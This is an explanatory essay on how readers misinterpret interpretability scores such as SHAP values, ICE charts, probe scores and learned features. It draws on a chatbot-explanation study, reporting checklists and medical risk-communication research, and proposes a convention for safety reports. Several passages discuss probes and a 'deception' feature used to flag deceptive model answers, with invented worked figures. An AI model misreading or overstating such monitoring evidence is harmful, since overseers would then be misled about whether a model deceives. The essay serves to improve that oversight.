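The study had 316 online participants, most of whom knew little about AI. They read about an AI system that scores applications for a higher credit card limit from 0 to 100 and approves those that score at least 50. Half the participants saw a chart of SHAP values, showing how much each of six factors had raised or lowered an applicant's score. The other half saw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) chart, a curve showing how the applicant's score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same.

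Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three levels of help. The first group got only the chart and a brief note on what it showed. The second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the chart couldn't answer a question and why. The third group used a full version of the chatbot, which also answered those questions with a more suitable chart or calculation. For example, if someone looking at SHAP values asked whether more loans would raise the applicant's score, the full chatbot could explain that SHAP values describe only the current score, then show an ICE chart for the number of loans.

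Everyone studied two applicants in this way and then, without the chatbot, answered ten questions about two new ones. The chart didn't contain the information needed to answer six of the questions, so the right answer to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct answers | Chart and note | Chatbot that explains limits | Chatbot that also answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, questions it can't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
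| ICE chart, questions it can't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP chart, questions it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Accuracy also rose on the questions the chart does answer, so the chatbots didn't simply teach people to say "cannot tell" more often. But participants with the full chatbot still drew about a third of the unsupported conclusions from SHAP charts.

Seeing a chart that answers a question can help readers notice that a different chart can't answer it. The researchers suggest that the contrast makes the original chart's limits clearer. This fits earlier research they cite on correcting misconceptions, which found that people revise a false belief more readily when they read what the error is, why it is wrong and what is correct than when they read only the correct information.

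Some of the improvement over the chart and note probably came from practice. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without. They had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant and were instructed to find out what the chart could and couldn't show. The instructions included suggested questions similar to those in the test, such as "Would improving this applicant's on-time payment rate increase their score?" The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since people spent about as long with each. Having the chatbot answer the question as well as explain the limits raised recognition of unsupported conclusions by 16 points for SHAP charts and 26 points for ICE charts.

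The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. There were six questions of one kind and four of the other, so the results for SHAP charts should give overall scores of about 44%, 62% and 72%, but the paper reports 49%, 62% and 76%. The order of the three conditions is the same either way.

Safety reports are fixed documents, but no group in this experiment read a written statement of a chart's limits. The brief note in the chart-only condition described what the chart shows, and people who had only that note recognised fewer than three in ten unsupported conclusions. A sentence on what the chart does not show might work better than that note, but it might work less well than a chatbot that responds to the reader's own question. In a check of 100 of the participants' questions, however, the chatbot chose the right tool for only 83.

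In the chatbot logs, more than three quarters of the questions people typed were ones their chart couldn't answer. For SHAP charts, the most common of these was what the applicant could change to get a different score. If readers of safety reports also want to know what would happen if something changed, the reports should include a measurement of that, so that readers don't try to work it out from a share of credit.

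### Why adding more charts did not correct the errors

A safety report might try to prevent misreading by printing several kinds of evidence side by side. Xuan and colleagues tried something similar when they interviewed nine people before the online experiment. They showed each person a SHAP chart, ICE charts and a counterfactual explanation, which lists the smallest changes that would get the application approved. These appeared one at a time, then all together on a dashboard that contained the answer to every question the researchers asked.

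Participants still made most of the mistakes they had made with the separate charts. They tended to pick a favourite chart and use it for everything. One had used the ICE charts to decide which factors mattered most, which those charts don't show. When the SHAP chart seemed to agree, this person took this as proof that the ICE charts could be read that way. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart, so they ignored it and relied on the ICE charts for questions that only the SHAP chart could answer.

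The interviewees then used an early version of the chatbot, which answered each question with the right chart but didn't explain why the earlier chart was the wrong one. This didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. One participant saw a chart ranking the factors by importance across all applicants and was confused that it differed from the ranking for a single applicant.

Nine interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, but they suggest a risk for anyone who reads a probe score, a feature activation and an attribution graph on the same page. A reader who wrongly takes all three as measures of how deceptive a model is will become more confident in that mistake when the three agree.

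### Three proposed checklists

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for papers that report attribution scores:

- **The question:** the model and the output it explains, what counts as an input and how the scores were processed for display, and the baseline.
- **The method:** how the method fills in missing inputs, which path or sampling scheme it follows, which mathematical properties it satisfies, and how large its approximation error is.
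- **The evidence:** the result of a check on a randomised model or randomised data, measures of accuracy and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

The item on how scores are displayed would prevent many of the errors that percentages and heatmaps cause. It requires authors to state whether they have taken absolute values or have normalized, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, combined or recoloured the scores. A reader who knows that a 44% share comes from absolute values can at least ask whether the input pushed the output up or down. This item is easy to forget. In both of Sarpong and Commey's own worked examples, the entry lists the inputs (14 columns of credit data in one, pixels in the other) but not how the scores are displayed.

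The worked examples are short, but only specialists could use them. One reports "infidelity = 0.012 at Gaussian noise σ = 0.1", which would mean nothing to most policymakers. The checklist also doesn't require authors to delete the word or feature they name and report what happens. Its accuracy measures summarise how well the scores match the model's behaviour overall, so they can look good even when the figure in a headline is misleading. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, "not as a community-ratified standard".

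Lin and Liu address a different mistake, treating a good test score as proof of a causal claim about a model's internals. They borrow their solution from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another must normally state the assumptions behind the claim. They would require authors to:

1. say in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or an association;
2. name the method that is supposed to establish the cause;
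3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or state what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the two-names circuit in GPT-2 Small, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every route the model uses to do the task. An 87% faithfulness score doesn't establish that. Lin and Liu give similar examples for other methods. If strengthening a learned feature changes behaviour, the feature can influence the model, but another set of features might describe the model equally well. If removing a component changes nothing, the information may be spread over many components rather than absent.

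The one-page checklist from Joshi and colleagues is mostly about wording. Authors write down exactly what they measured, whether their method provides evidence of association, intervention or a counterfactual, and which of these their claim requires. If the claim requires more than the method provides, they have to run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb, such as "correlates with" instead of "implements". They also list the explanations they haven't ruled out (for example, a probe might be detecting word length instead of meaning), what they varied to test the result, and where the result stops applying. A finding about English grammar in GPT-2 Small, for instance, may not hold for other languages or larger models.

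This is the easiest of the three proposals to adopt, because a writer can change a verb without running another experiment. Its main weakness is that it treats "encodes" inconsistently, as described earlier. A safety report can avoid this problem by saying that "a probe can predict" the property from the activations.

All three proposals are for researchers and their reviewers. They would help experts catch mistakes, but someone who reads only the summary of a safety report would benefit mainly from the improvements in wording.

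### What risk communication has tested

Researchers in medicine and statistics have much more experience testing how readers understand numbers than interpretability researchers do. One of their best-supported methods for reducing misreading is to replace conditional probabilities with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single starting group.

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a standard example about breast cancer screening. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. From these counts, a reader can see that only 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results have cancer, or about 7.8%. The same information is much harder to use as percentages (1% of women have cancer, 80% of those test positive, and so do 9.6% of the rest).

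Doctors have trouble with the percentages too. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists in which only 21% worked out the right answer to a question like this from conditional probabilities. After the researchers taught them to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. Printing natural frequencies without teaching might not help as much, but the article also cites a Cochrane systematic review of medical research, which concluded that both health professionals and consumers understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009), a randomised trial about cholesterol drugs, likewise suggests that natural frequencies are probably the best way to present a treatment's effects.

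*Knowledge translation of prediction rules* applies this to rules that classify patients as "at risk", which closely resemble a probe that flags answers as deceptive. To judge such a rule, people need to know how often its classifications are right and how common the condition is. If a safety report says only that a probe "catches 95% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate", readers have to work this out themselves. They could see it directly from counts like those given earlier for such a probe (95 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 answers). Such counts require an estimate of how many answers are deceptive. If the developer doesn't have one, the report could give counts for two or three plausible rates.

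Natural frequencies work only for numbers that are frequencies. Rewriting "this phrase received 62% of the credit" as "62 out of 100" would make the misreading worse, because readers might think it means 62 out of 100 messages. The format also can't remove readers' expectations. *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* describes an experiment in which 265 undergraduates received data, some believable and some not, as natural frequencies or arrays of icons. As the title indicates, their prior beliefs still affected their reasoning. A reader who already suspects a model of deception may therefore misjudge even a well-presented alarm rate.

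Medical researchers also warn against percentages with an unclear reference point. *Communicating study results to our patients* discusses an operation for broken collarbones that reduces by 79% the risk that the bone won't heal. In the same study, the operation prevents one such failure for every nine people treated. Together, these figures imply that the risk falls from about 14% to about 3%, but a "79% reduction" could equally describe a fall from 1% to 0.2%. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* recommends that clinicians favour absolute risks over relative ones. Describing a learned feature as at "80% of its maximum" has the same problem, since a reader can't tell what the maximum was.

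### Printing a range does little harm to trust

Experiments suggest that whether readers lose trust in a report that admits uncertainty depends on how the report expresses it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some of those who read about unemployment saw only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

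The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in the report's writers. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by about three quarters of a standard deviation and trust in the writers slightly.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source, even though the top of the range is twice the estimate. Saying only that the percentage was uncertain could lower trust in both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range to predictions had a similarly small effect.

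These results support printing "69% (range 61–75%)" and dropping phrases such as "results should be interpreted with caution". But the experiments measured trust rather than understanding. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, and readers' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. They suspect that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide without something to compare it with. Anyone writing a safety report should therefore explain what difference the range makes, for example whether the conclusion would change at either end.

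### A short convention for safety reports

The checklists and the evidence from readers suggest seven things to report with any rescaled score. The table lists each with an error it could prevent and the evidence that it helps readers.

| What to report | A misreading it could prevent | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value and unit | "62%" is a change in probability | none for these scores |
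| Reference point | two percentages are comparable when their baselines or maximums differ | medical guidance on risks favours it; no test for these scores |
| Display transform | a 44% share must have pushed the output up | none |
| Uncertainty, as a range | the figure is exact | tested on other statistics, mainly for effects on trust |
| Score on a random or control case | any high score is a discovery | none |
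| Measured removal effect | the share predicts what would happen without the input | tested indirectly, with a chatbot that answered readers' questions |
| One sentence on what does not follow | the score answers a question that it doesn't | tested as part of a chatbot's replies |

The last two rows have the best support because they correspond to the two things the full chatbot did in the Explanation Navigator study. However, nobody in that study read them as sentences in a report. The other rows rest mainly on reasoning about how the scores work.

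The right control depends on the score. For a probe, it could be the same probe trained on shuffled labels; for a circuit, random circuits of the same size; for a learned feature, its activation during ordinary honest work; and for an attribution score, the top score in messages where the model found nothing wrong.

### Rewriting "62% of the decision"

The invented sentence "this phrase accounts for 62% of the decision" shows what the convention changes. Suppose a message contains two suspicious phrases, A and B, and the model flags any message to which it gives at least a 50% probability of being a threat. The analysts run the model four times, replacing the missing phrases with neutral text:

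| Phrases left in the message | Log-odds of "threat" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 5% |
| Only B | 0.8 | 69% |
| Only A | 2.0 | 88% |
| Both | 2.0 | 88% |

Averaged over the two orders, phrase A's Shapley value is:

φ_A = ½ [2.0 − (−3.0)] + ½ [2.0 − 0.8] = 3.1

The total to divide is 2.0 − (−3.0) = 5.0, so phrase A gets 3.1 / 5.0 = 62% of the credit. But deleting phrase A lowers the probability by only 19 points, and the model still flags the message. Phrase B gets the other 38%, although deleting it changes nothing.

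**Before:**

> This phrase accounts for 62% of the decision.

**After:**

> The model gave this message an 88% probability of being a threat. When we replaced phrase A with neutral text, the probability fell to 69% (61–75% across 20 different replacements), so the model would still have flagged the message. Phrase A's SHAP score was +3.1 in log-odds (range 2.8–3.4), measured against the same message with both phrases replaced. The two phrases' scores total +5.0, so phrase A gets 62% of the credit. Both scores were positive and we did not clip them. In 100 harmless messages with two phrases, the higher score averaged +0.3. The 62% does not measure how far the probability would fall without phrase A, or how much the phrase matters in other messages.

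The comparison with harmless messages is useful because the raw values, 3.1 and 0.3, clearly show a difference in the overall size of the scores that the percentage does not show.

The new version is much longer, so most of it belongs in the technical part of a report. For a summary, the removal effect is enough:

> Without phrase A, the model's probability of "threat" would have been 69% instead of 88%, still high enough to flag the message.

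This version leaves out the 62%. Readers don't need it to understand how the phrase affected this verdict, because the share doesn't measure that effect.

The convention works for other scores too. Suppose a report states that "the model's deception feature was at 0.8". A better version, again with invented results, might read:

> A feature we labelled "deception" reached an activation of 32, or 80% of its highest value in a sample of 3 million tokens, while the model wrote this answer. It also reached at least 32 in 12 of 200 answers we had checked and found honest. Switching the feature off left the answer unchanged in 19 of 20 reruns. The activation does not show that the answer is deceptive or that the feature caused the answer.

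The added results make the evidence look much weaker than "0.8" did, but different results could have made it look stronger. If the feature had stayed below 32 in all 200 honest answers, and switching it off had made the model tell the truth in most reruns, readers would have good reason to take the evidence seriously.

### Unread disclosures

Long disclosures often go unread, which is probably the most serious problem with the convention. In the QCancer experiment described earlier, participants did badly at defining a percentage one page after reading a note that defined it. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing all of an explanation's limits at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter. Their chatbot mentions a limit only when a question makes it relevant.

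Readers can't ask a report questions, but its authors can predict the most likely one, answer it beside the number, and leave the other limits to an appendix. Readers who see a share of credit will probably want to know what would happen without the input, while those who see a deception probe's score will probably want to know how often a flagged answer is really deceptive. The answer can be in plain words. For example, the chatbot's instructions for SHAP charts include the statement that the chart "does not predict what happens if you change your factors".

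Admitting limits may also make a report look less impressive. People who used the chatbot that only explained limits rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people who saw the chart and note did. The rating recovered when the chatbot also answered their questions. A company worried about this has an incentive to measure the removal effect instead of just admitting that it hasn't.

*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary drawn from a systematic review of studies on health numbers, gives reason to be cautious about using interactive reports to avoid the problem of length. The Explanation Navigator's results shouldn't be taken as support for interactive charts in general, because its chatbot did something that most interactive charts don't do.

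Authors may also learn to fill in a checklist without thinking. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that each assumption comes with a real test or a finding that would count against it. The removal effect is harder to fake because an auditor with access to the model can repeat the measurement.

### The cost and side effects of interventions

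Measuring the effect of one input often takes less computation than calculating its share. Calculating an exact Shapley value for a phrase in a ten-phrase message requires the model's output for all 1,024 combinations of phrases. Deleting the phrase the report names takes one extra run, and trying 20 replacements for it takes 20. Testing a general claim, such as that a feature drives deception across thousands of conversations, takes more runs, but a claim that broad needs more evidence anyway.

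Interventions can also produce artefacts. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a model's output can change just because an edited input is unlike the training data. Trying several natural replacements and reporting the range of results reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Backup components inside a model can also hide the effect of removing another component. The safest wording describes the edit ("when we replaced phrase A with neutral text") and leaves out broader claims about what the phrase or component "does".

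Readers don't automatically understand removal effects either. In the QCancer experiment, they were not significantly better at defining removal effects than at defining SHAP values. Writing out the resulting prediction ("69% instead of 88%") might help because it leaves less for the reader to calculate, but the experiment didn't test this wording separately. A report that lists several removal effects should also state that they don't add up to the total.

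### When the percentage should stay

Percentages are often the best way to make a comparison, such as the earlier one of how much six models rely on text and images. Removing every percentage from safety reports would make such comparisons harder.

A report can keep the percentage but should also state what it is a percentage of. In the example above, the reader would see "62% of 5.0" for the threatening message and perhaps "62% of 0.5" for a harmless one. A report that compares several cases should use one reference for all of them, just as heatmaps need a shared colour scale, and print the raw total for each.
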